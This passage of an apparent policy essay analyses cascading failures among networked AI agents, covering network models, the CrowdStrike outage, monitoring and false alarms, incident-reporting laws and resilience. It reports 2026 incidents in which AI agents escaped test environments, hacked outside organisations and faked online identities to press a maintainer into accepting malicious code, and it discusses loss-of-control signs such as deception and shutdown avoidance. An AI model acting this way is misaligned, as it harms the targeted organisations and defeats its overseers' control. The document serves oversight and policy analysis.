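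Air traffic control supports both sides. Perrow says it became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes kept aircraft apart. Controllers can catch one another's mistakes partly because each aircraft has miles of empty air around it. Structure is therefore the more urgent need for AI agents. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can wave off a jet seconds before it lands, but agents act on one another's messages almost immediately, which leaves nobody time to intervene. Carrier crews also learn from years of work with much the same equipment, while a company may replace the model inside its agents several times a year.

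### A cascade worked by hand

Network models describe more exactly how connections affect cascades. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) assumes that each member of a network changes state when the fraction of its neighbours that have changed reaches that member's threshold.

Suppose six AI agents exchange market reports along a line, A–B–C–D–E–F, and each reads only its immediate neighbours' reports. An agent accepts a false report if at least 40 per cent of the agents it reads have accepted it. An agent with two neighbours therefore accepts the report once one of them has (50 per cent), but an agent with three neighbours accepts it only once two have, because one in three is only 33 per cent.

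If A accepts a false report, half of B's neighbours are wrong, so B accepts it too. C follows B, D follows C, and the error spreads to F, leaving all six agents wrong.

If C is also connected to F, it reads B, D and F. When A fails first, B still follows, but only one of C's three neighbours is wrong, so C stays correct and the cascade ends with two wrong agents. When D fails first, C stays correct initially, but E follows D, and F follows E. Two of C's three neighbours are now wrong, so C fails, and B and A follow.

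| Design | Wrong agents if A fails first | Wrong agents if D fails first |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 6 | 6 |
| Line with C–F added | 2 | 6 |
| Line with C–D removed | 3 | 3 |

Adding a connection helps against some failures but leaves the worst case as bad as before. A manager who had seen only failures that began at A or B would think the system safe. Removing the connection between C and D halves the worst case, but A, B and C then no longer receive any information from D, E and F.

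For large random networks, Watts derived the condition under which a single failure can set off a cascade across much of the network:

sum over all k of [k × (k − 1) × share of members with k neighbours × share of those that are vulnerable] > average number of neighbours

A member is vulnerable if one failed neighbour is enough to tip it, meaning its threshold is at most 1 ÷ k. Dividing the left side of the condition by the right gives the reproduction number, R, for this kind of spread, so the condition is that R exceeds 1.

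With a threshold of 18 per cent, a single failed neighbour can tip any member that has up to five neighbours. Very large cascades are then possible when the average number of neighbours is between about one and six. Below that range the network is too fragmented for a failure to travel far, and above it most members have too many sound neighbours for one failure to tip them. Just below the upper limit, the network looks safe but can still fail completely. In one set of 1,000 trials at that level, one shock brought down the whole network while the other 999 had little effect, and nothing distinguished that shock in advance.

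The case for looser connections therefore depends on how agents treat the messages they receive. In the earlier example of agents with nine or eleven recipients, each recipient had its own 10 per cent chance of accepting an error, so every extra connection added danger. Under Watts's rule, an extra connection can make an agent safer by giving it another source to compare. Before a company decides which connections to cut, it needs to know whether its agents compare several sources or act on any message they receive. Watts's networks were also random, which real ones seldom are, and Watts noted the lack of data on the sizes of real cascades.

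### When two networks depend on each other

The case is stronger when one system cannot work without another. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) models two networks, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. To work, each must also stay connected to the main body of its own network.

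Suppose some power stations fail. Their computers lose power, and other computers connected through them are cut off from the main network. Those computers stop too, so the stations they control go down, which isolates more stations. The failure passes back and forth between power stations and computers until it dies out or nothing is left.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much of each network must survive the first failure to prevent total collapse. If each member has *k* connections on average, a single random network keeps a working core as long as more than 1 ÷ *k* of its members survive. Two interdependent networks need more than 2.4554 ÷ *k*. When members average four connections, a single network can lose almost 75 per cent of them at random before its core disappears, but the interdependent pair can lose only about 39 per cent.

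The collapse is also more sudden than in a single network, where the working core shrinks gradually to nothing as members are lost. In the joined pair, about 31 per cent of members are still working just before the critical point, and almost none are working just beyond it. An operator watching the number of working members would get little warning.

A single network with a few highly connected hubs withstands random failures well, because most failures miss the hubs. When two such networks depend on each other, the same design makes the pair more fragile, because a hub in one may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and fail with it. Engineers who strengthen each network separately may therefore make the combined system weaker.

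The danger to real infrastructure is smaller than in the model, because many control computers have batteries and staff can run some equipment by hand. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that if few enough members depend on the other network, the collapse becomes gradual again. Owners can therefore avoid a sudden collapse by giving enough members a way to keep working on their own, without separating the networks completely.

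### The CrowdStrike outage

Systems can also fail together without passing anything to one another. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small update to its Falcon software, which monitors Windows computers for attacks. The update required the software to check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one, and many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

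CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but these included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over the following days.

The crashed computers did not infect others, so isolating them would have protected nobody. Perrow calls this kind of link a common-mode connection, in which one component serves many parts of a system. Prior review also failed, because the program CrowdStrike used to check such updates had a fault of its own and let this one through.

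A staged rollout would have limited the damage. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those 8.5 million computers and waited two hours before sending it to the rest, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. The company withdrew the real update after 78 minutes, so it would have had time to cancel the next stage. Customers could already delay new versions of Falcon itself, but updates of this kind went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages and given customers more control over the timing.

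Delaying these updates is risky because they exist to stop new attacks. For two hours, 99 per cent of customers would have lacked the latest protection, which could matter if an attack was spreading at the time. Staging also only works if somebody notices the fault during the first stage. Crashes are easy to notice, but an update that made the software fail to detect one kind of attack could pass every stage.

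### Many companies, few models

AI has the same weakness in a less visible form. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, says that a few similar models are likely to power many of the world's agents, because the best models cost so much to build. Applications that look unrelated would then share flaws and biases. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adds that an attack that works on one application may work on others built on the same or similar models.

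Shared models also undermine the common safeguard of having one agent check another's work. Suppose two models each get 2 per cent of cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 0.04 per cent of cases. If the second model also fails on half the cases the first gets wrong, both will be wrong in 1 per cent, or 25 times as many. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that the agents' agreement then looks like evidence that the answer is right.

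In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) share the Bank of England's concern about herding among trading agents, which could happen without any contact between the agents. They see a similar danger in online moderation, where several platforms' systems could converge on the same wrong standard for what people may post.

A second problem is that errors can build up when agents read one another's output. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, the model used the new text to answer factual questions about the article. It got about 96 per cent right at first and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost only about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, which a tester who checked a single rewrite might well accept. Today's models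 would probably lose less each time, but small losses would still compound over a long enough chain.

Deliberate attacks can spread much faster. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image could compromise a network of up to a million agents through their routine exchanges. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of compromised agents doubled at each step, for example, 20 steps would reach a million.

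Kolt and colleagues conclude that regulators should look closely at how connected an AI system is, as well as what it can do. A capable model in a closed environment probably poses less severe risks than one linked to water treatment or electricity. They criticise the EU's AI Act for defining systemic risk in a way that largely ignores cascades. They also favour acting before the evidence is complete, because the harm from waiting can multiply as a failure spreads, while the burden of an early precaution usually grows at a steady rate. That argument is sound for connections to critical infrastructure, which a regulator can identify in advance. It is weaker for ordinary business software, where nobody yet knows which connections are dangerous and a mistaken rule could burden thousands of companies.

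### What looser connections cost

The most direct remedy is to separate the systems. If a company divides 1,000 agents into 20 groups of 50 with no contact between groups, the number of pairs that can exchange messages falls from 499,500 to 24,500, and an error that spreads by message can reach at most 50 agents. But a task that needs two groups must go through a checkpoint, which takes time and may become a common point of failure.

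Buffers slow a failure instead of confining it. The retailer's ten-minute hold on refunds does little harm, but the same hold at each of the five handovers in a chain of six agents would add 50 minutes to every job and remove much of the reason for using agents.

A company can also limit what agents accept from one another. It can make them exchange fixed forms instead of free text, or send each agent back to the original document instead of the previous agent's summary. In the rewriting experiment, that would have prevented the losses from compounding. These limits require more computing and reduce flexibility, since a fixed form has no space for an unexpected problem.

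A less obvious drawback of using several suppliers is that outages become more frequent. Suppose the retailer runs all 300 refund agents on one model, and each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of a serious outage in a year. Splitting the agents equally among three independent suppliers cuts the chance of losing all 300 from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the chance of at least one outage rises to 27 per cent, and the average loss stays at 30 agents a year. Diversity is therefore worth paying for only where losing everything is more than three times as bad as losing a third. That may not be true for a retailer, but it surely is for a city's hospitals, because two hospitals can take the patients of one that fails, but nobody can take them if all three fail.

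These costs explain why companies seldom loosen connections on their own. Perrow observed that competition pushes operators to run risky systems hotter and faster. A firm that adds slack pays for it every day, but much of the benefit goes to others that a cascade would have reached. A single model used throughout is also easier to maintain than several. Some connections also make systems safer, as when an electricity grid short of power draws on its neighbours.

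### Whether regulators can order diversity

If the benefits go largely to others, that is a reason to regulate, but under existing rules regulators mostly supervise dependence without reducing it. Reed and colleagues describe two regimes for finance. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) brings critical technology suppliers under oversight, and Britain's regime for critical third parties could do the same for major AI providers, as the Treasury Committee wanted. Designated suppliers would have governance duties like those of the financial firms they serve. DORA also requires banks to assess their reliance on any one supplier and plan how to leave it. Neither regime requires a bank to choose a different model from its competitors.

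Banking has a precedent for a firmer rule. International standards generally limit a bank's exposure to any one borrower or group of connected borrowers to 25 per cent of its core capital. A similar rule might limit the share of a bank's critical work that can run on one model. But a loan has a definite size, whereas a bank may depend on a model without knowing it, through software it has bought. Hammond and colleagues suggest documenting which products rely on which models and data, and regulators would need these records before they could enforce any limit.

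Even then, two suppliers might not provide two independent systems. Hammond and colleagues note that developers train their models on overlapping data, so a rule that counted suppliers could make companies pay for variety they did not get. It would be better to run the candidate models on the same difficult cases and measure how often they fail together, although such a test can cover only the cases somebody thought to include. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced models, which also limits how many suppliers regulators can require banks to use.

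Staged updates are more practical to require because they do not depend on having more suppliers. Hammond and colleagues include gradual deployment of model updates among their remedies. A developer could move a small share of each industry's customers to a new version first, so that a fault would not hit every bank or hospital at once. This would not help with a flaw that every version already shares.

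## The case for finding and reporting failures sooner

Other remedies besides staged updates also depend on somebody noticing the fault. Engineers can shut down a failing system only if they know it is failing, and can separate two systems only if they know the two are connected. People who put detection first therefore argue that seeing a failure earlier makes every other response work better.

They also argue that opacity is partly a choice. Nobody can yet read an AI model's reasons from the numbers inside it, but a company can decide whether to list its agents, record what they do and tell others about a near miss. These steps cost money but don't require a scientific advance.

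The overnight example ended with 16,384 faulty agents. A monitor that raised the alarm after 15 minutes would have cut the total to about 360, even if the later steps had taken just as long. Approving a shutdown in advance as well would have cut it to about 45.

### What managers watch

Managers first need a register of agents, because they cannot tell whether an agent is behaving oddly unless they know it exists and what it is for. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) quotes two questions a company should be able to answer: can it spot an AI operating inside its network, and can it shut that AI down fast? A register like the one for the invoice agents helps with both. Any agent on the network that is missing from the register should raise an alarm.

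Ordinary security software looks for malware, stolen passwords and break-ins, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that many AI incidents involve none of these. If someone talks a customer-service chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the request and reply look normal on the network. Logs therefore have to record what the agent was asked, which tools it used, what data it touched and what it did.

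With good logs, a monitor can compare each agent's activity with its purpose and its past behavior. A refund agent that starts reading staff records at 3 a.m. deserves attention even if someone once gave it permission. People still have to take such signals seriously, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on loss of control warns that they often dismiss early signs in live systems as "glitches".

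Managers should also count near misses, such as an action that a control blocked or an error that a colleague caught. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes one from before the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI's earlier models met the same obstacle in their test environment and gave up. A company needs several hundred records to measure how readily failures spread, and it can collect that many near misses much sooner because they are far more common than failures. They are a good substitute only if caught errors spread the same way as harmful ones.

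An alert is useless if it reaches nobody who can act, as Knight Capital's 97 unread emails were. At the online retailer, an alert about a refund agent could work like this:

1. The monitor pauses the agent and pages the duty engineer.
2. If the engineer does not respond within two minutes, the monitor pages the deputy.
3. If neither has responded after five minutes, the monitor pauses all the refund agents.
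4. Once the agents are under control, the engineer tells the legal team, which decides whether the company has to report the incident.

### Ten thousand alarms a day

The main practical obstacle is false alarms. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. That sounds excellent, but harmless actions are so much more common that they supply nearly all the alarms:

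real alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 834 hours a day. At six hours of checking per shift, that requires about 140 people on duty every day and nearly 200 on the payroll. They would also soon start missing real alarms, because someone who has dismissed 999 false alarms in a row will probably dismiss the next one too. A company with only 20 checkers a day could examine about 1,440 alarms and, with no way to sort them, would see one or two of the ten real ones.

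The table compares some ways to improve on this.

| Monitor | Alarms a day | Real alarms | Harmful actions missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 834 |
| Catches 99.9%, wrongly flags 1% | 10,010 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 834 |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,010 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 84 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 109 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
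| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%, then a second automatic check | 209 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 17 |

Reducing false alarms helps much more than improving the catch rate, because the monitor already misses only one harmful action every ten days. The monitor that catches only 90 per cent may be the best of the first four in practice, because two people could check all its alarms properly. But it would be a poor choice if a single missed action could destroy a database.

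The last row shows automatic triage. A second program examines every alarm and passes on 95 per cent of the real ones and 2 per cent of the false ones, so three people on duty are enough. But the company misses about four harmful actions a week instead of fewer than one. The figures also assume that the two programs make unrelated mistakes. The second program should use a different model and different information, such as the customer's order history, to make that more likely.

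Triage can also account for the stakes. The company could hold every flagged action until the second check clears it, which would delay only 1 per cent of its agents' work. A flagged $20 refund might go through after a few seconds, while a flagged instruction to delete records waits for a person.

Cascades are easier to detect than isolated errors. The first monitor in the table raises about seven alarms a minute on a normal day. If a failure starts causing 50 harmful actions a minute, that rises to about 56, and an engineer can tell that something is wrong without checking any individual alarm. If false alarms arrive independently, a rule that pages the engineer at 25 alarms a minute would almost never go off by chance. A monitor that is very poor at picking out ten bad actions in a million can therefore still give a useful early warning of a cascade, as long as the agents' harmful actions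 are a kind it recognises.

### How long the law allows

Monitoring protects the company that does it, and reporting laws exist partly to warn other companies with the same flaw. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns high-risk systems, describes reporting as an "early warning system" that lets authorities identify harmful patterns. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Three American states have since passed their own laws.

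| Law | What a company must report | Reporting window | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, or a reasonable belief that one has occurred | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | January 2027 |
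| Illinois's SB 315 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours in some cases | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | "Without undue delay" | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | October 2024 |
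| DORA, for EU finance | A major technology incident | 4 hours after the firm classes it as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; an update within 72 hours and a final report a month later | January 2025 |

Illinois's law follows the definitions and thresholds of California's and New York's but adds a compulsory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that California requires a company to report an incident only when it has definitely happened, while the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* confirms that in New York a reasonable belief that one has happened is enough.

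The EU's AI Act sets no fixed deadline for reporting failures of general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 sets some, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The AI laws cover the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's, for example, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. If the online retailer's refund agents failed overnight, none of the three state laws would require the retailer to report it, even though it would know far more about the failure than the model's developer. DORA and NIS2 instead require the organisation that runs the service, such as a bank or a power company, to report. This works better for cascades, because the organisation using the agents usually sees what they were connected to.

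California's reporting window also starts only when a company discovers the incident. About a week after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI found evidence that they had escaped, and a shorter window would not have reduced that delay.

### Incidents below the threshold

A reporting window is irrelevant if the law does not count the incident. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

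- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

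A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* begins its definition with the same words as California's.

The 2026 breakouts do not fit these categories easily. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did no serious damage to property. The fourth kind of incident is the closest match, because the models got past OpenAI's controls, and OpenAI was testing their hacking ability, not trying to provoke deception. But an authority would still have to show that the episode made a catastrophe materially more likely and that the models deceived OpenAI. They may only have exploited a software flaw. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, think the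 attack probably falls below all three states' thresholds. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no breakout so far has clearly met the thresholds.

Shortening the window from 15 days to 72 hours therefore changes nothing for incidents like these. New York's "reasonable belief" standard doesn't help either, because it lowers the certainty a company needs but leaves the severity threshold unchanged. NIS2 is better here because it also covers incidents that could have caused serious harm. An AI law with the same trigger would cover many near misses.

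Without a clear duty to report failures, companies have sometimes been slow to disclose them. Fischer and Presta describe two cases from 2026. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

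The two delays are not quite comparable, since one concerns a government and the other the public. OpenAI's delay is more troubling for anyone trying to contain a failure, because the owner of a breached system needs to know at once which data and passwords to protect. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

### The EU's first test

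OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, but whether it had to is disputed. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). Fischer and Presta doubt that this definition covers the attack. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) also questions whether OpenAI had to report the attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it did, but that the rule may not cover future incidents.

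Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The EU's AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a summit in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

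The Commission can at least demand answers, whereas Covino and colleagues note that in the United States what the public learns depends on voluntary disclosure. However, Virkkunen announced the requests three months after the attack. An investigation that slow may improve the next test environment, but it comes far too late to limit the damage from the last one.

### Shared alerts and warning levels

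Covino and colleagues want American policymakers to address models that developers use internally, because the Hugging Face attack began with a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. They propose standard rules on what an incident report contains, who receives it and when, and they want agencies to have the staff and secure systems to check it. Their questions for Congress include how often companies' internal agents exceeded their authority in the past year, and how many of those incidents the companies disclosed. The answers would give the first real count of near misses across the industry.

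The memo also proposes ways to respond faster. A common format for alerts would let one company's security team understand another's warning immediately. Agents that deal with critical infrastructure would carry verifiable identifiers so defenders could trace an attack to its source, though a stray or malicious agent may carry none. The main model and cloud providers would run an exchange to detect and disrupt hostile agents together. These measures suit fast failures better than a longer report to a ministry does.

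The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, approaches the problem as an intelligence agency would. Its paper *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven signs that people may be losing control of a system, including deception, efforts to avoid shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and then grades the overall danger.

| Level | Main signs |
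|---|---|
| 0 | None in research, testing or live use |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in live use, or several studies that find the same sign |
| 3 | A consistent pattern across live systems, or two or more signs together in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail, corrections do not work and harm occurs on a large scale |

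In August, the Institute for Security and Technology rated three sets of incidents at level 2: the Hugging Face attack, the Claude models' break-ins during Anthropic's evaluations, and agents' unauthorised actions in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It found that all three happened without real-time monitoring. The rating is open to question. In the British tests, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The Institute for Security and Technology found three signs in that case, and finding three is one of the markers of level 4. It may have chosen the lower level because the incident was isolated and caused no known harm, but the scale does not make clear how many of a level's conditions must be met.

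A warning level can help a government decide how many inspectors to hire or a company decide how closely to watch its agents. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, similarly uses three severity classes to match the response to the danger. But neither scheme guarantees a warning in time to act. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it once they detect a problem.

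### The objections to reporting

A wider reporting trigger could overwhelm a small agency. If 1,000 companies each reported five near misses a week, and each report took an official two hours, the agency would need about 250 full-time officials just to read them. It would also take on the companies' problem of dealing with false alarms. Companies could instead send most near misses as quarterly counts on a standard form and immediately report only those that might soon affect somebody else. Agencies would still need money and expertise. New York will fund its new AI office with fees on developers, which seems fair, since developers create the work.

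Companies also object, correctly, that early reports are often wrong, but a warning can be useful before anyone knows the cause. Before OpenAI was publicly identified as the source, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had attacked it, so other companies could already start looking for similar activity. DORA and NIS2 deal with the problem by asking for a brief warning first and details later. California lets developers amend their reports, so its 15-day window is hard to defend as time to get the facts right.

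Fear of lawsuits is a better reason for silence, and legislators have tried to reduce that fear. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. The European Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. In New York, a company can distinguish what it controlled from what others did (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Aviation goes further. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and controllers since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar scheme for AI would probably bring in more reports of near misses, but it should not protect a company that conceals harm from the people it has hurt.

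Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for failures. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own test records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to disclose. Illinois's required audits may help, if the auditors examine monitoring as well as paperwork. Employees can also report failures, but San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that late changes to California's bill excluded most AI company workers from its protections.

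The most basic objection is that a report does not stop a cascade. Even DORA's four-hour reporting deadline is more than five times as long as Knight Capital's failure lasted. Reporting can only protect organisations that the failure has not yet reached. Suppose ten companies use the same faulty agent, and each has a 5 per cent chance a day of the fault appearing. One company fails, and the other nine can fix the problem as soon as they hear about it. If the warning takes 15 days, on average about five of the nine will have failed by then. If it takes three days, between one and two will have failed, and if it takes one day, about 0.5.

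That benefit depends on the authority passing the warning on. California's law allows officials to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention other developers or their customers. It also requires an anonymised annual summary, which will come far too late for the other nine companies. With the direct exchange that Covino and colleagues propose, an alert could reach those companies within minutes, soon enough for their automatic stops to act on it. But if the stops acted on every alert without checking it, one company's false alarm could shut down all ten.

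## The case for resilience and rules that adapt

Every remedy so far requires someone to know in advance what to test, what to measure or how to recognise harmful behaviour. Supporters of resilience doubt that anyone will know enough, because agents, suppliers and customers can combine in too many ways to list. Since the next serious cascade will probably be one that nobody prepared for, they argue that society should be able to absorb and recover from many kinds of failure, and that rules should change as people learn more. A hospital that can run for two days without its computers can cope with a faulty update, a hostile agent or a flooded data centre without its managers having to guess which will come first.

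### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known version of this argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). The book, as quoted in *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007), defines anticipation as "a mode of control by a central mind" that tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage, for example by forbidding the sale of a drug. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear and to learn from them.

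Wildavsky thought resilience was usually the better strategy. A safeguard against one predicted danger is wasted if the prediction is wrong, and it uses up resources that could have helped against other dangers. Money, skills and spare capacity are useful in almost any emergency. He also thought societies become safer by taking risks and correcting their mistakes, so a ban on risky experiments can leave people less safe.

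Anticipation makes more sense than resilience when people can predict a danger and know how to prevent it, or when they could not recover from it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) described a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe, so it would have to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. Cascading AI failures are hard to predict, which favours resilience, but some of them could spread beyond recovery, which favours anticipation.

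Suppose a company faces 20 possible failures. Each has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 million. A safeguard costs $50,000 a year and prevents one failure that the company has foreseen. A general recovery programme, with backups, spare staff and regular practice, costs $500,000 a year and halves the damage from any failure. The table shows the average yearly saving after these costs.

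| Failures foreseen | Safeguards only | Recovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 20 | $0.75 million | $1.5 million | $1.75 million |
| 10 of 20 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| 15 of 20 | $2.25 million | $1.5 million | $2.25 million |
| 20 of 20 | $3 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |

Recovery alone beats safeguards alone when the company can foresee fewer than half of its failures. The company cannot count the failures it has not thought of, so it does not know what share of its failures it can foresee. Doing both is the sensible choice, because it costs at most $500,000 more than the best alternative. But if the damage were permanent, the company would waste $500,000 every year on a recovery programme that saved nothing.

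### Reforming institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make resilience central to AI policy. Their November essay announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They consider advanced AI a transformative technology with broad potential benefits, but they expect the pace of societal change to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI's capabilities. They see institutions, the established ways of organising knowledge, work and governance, as a source of stability that still needs serious reform. They also want many kinds of defence against AI risks. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, is only one of these, and they call resilience "the most neglected component today".

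Kapoor and colleagues contrast this position with two others. One is the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, which they attribute to many AI chief executives and, more surprisingly, to some of the industry's strongest critics. The other is that existing organisations and professions are fixed and technology must fit around them. They accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient instead of accepting their length as fixed.

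AI systems that are adopted slowly can still fail quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that attackers do not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption, so outsiders can cause harm before a company has adopted anything. Narayanan and Kapoor expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not think controls on developers can be the only defence.

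Resilience may be less neglected than it was. In *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, Woollaston (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI" and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500 per cent in a year. Neither figure measures whether hospitals or power companies can recover faster.

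In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a reply to Kapoor and colleagues, Neely (2026) concedes that organisations that redesign themselves quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept. Neely still argues that doing nothing is not neutral, because AI tools will arrive anyway and existing habits will shape how people use them. That is a good reason to start early, but a manager should find out which failures an approval step catches before abolishing it.

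### Rules with revision built in

Lawmakers face the same uncertainty, since they have to write rules before they know how a technology will behave. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a paper published by George Washington University in September 2026, recommends making rules for new technologies adaptive by default. Regulators would check what a rule had achieved, review it at set intervals and update it as evidence arrived.

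The paper adds two recommendations for problems that regular review may not solve. First, regulators should specify possible extreme outcomes and work through scenarios before one occurs. Second, because companies may find ways around a rule and the public may turn against it, regulators should plan to cope with some of the harm as well as to prevent it. A strict limit on AI agents at banks, for example, could push the same work to less regulated firms. The paper draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener's idea that regulation is itself a kind of technology, with benefits and side effects.

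Wiener has also studied why governments learn so little from their own rules. *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (Wiener and Bennear, 2019) describes the usual American review, in which an agency asks whether one of its existing rules is still relevant and what it costs. This can make that rule cheaper, but it teaches the government little about which kinds of rule work. A later version of the paper separates the goals of checking whether a rule is still needed, improving it, and learning how to regulate better. It notes that every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, yet progress has been slow.

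How fast a rule adapts depends largely on what triggers a change. Suppose an authority limits each AI agent at a bank to nine recipients and reviews the limit every two years. On average, a year will pass between new evidence appearing and the next review. If amending the rule takes another six months, the average total delay is 18 months, the same as for the slow review in the earlier example.

The authority could instead write the change into the original rule. If banks' reports showed that each failure was causing more than 0.8 others on average, the limit would fall to five recipients the following month. If each recipient has a 10 per cent chance of accepting an error, this would cut the average from 0.9 to 0.5. The automatic change is much faster, but it responds only to the measure its drafters chose. It therefore still relies on anticipation, and the scheduled review is needed for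 problems they did not foresee.

### Approving changes in advance

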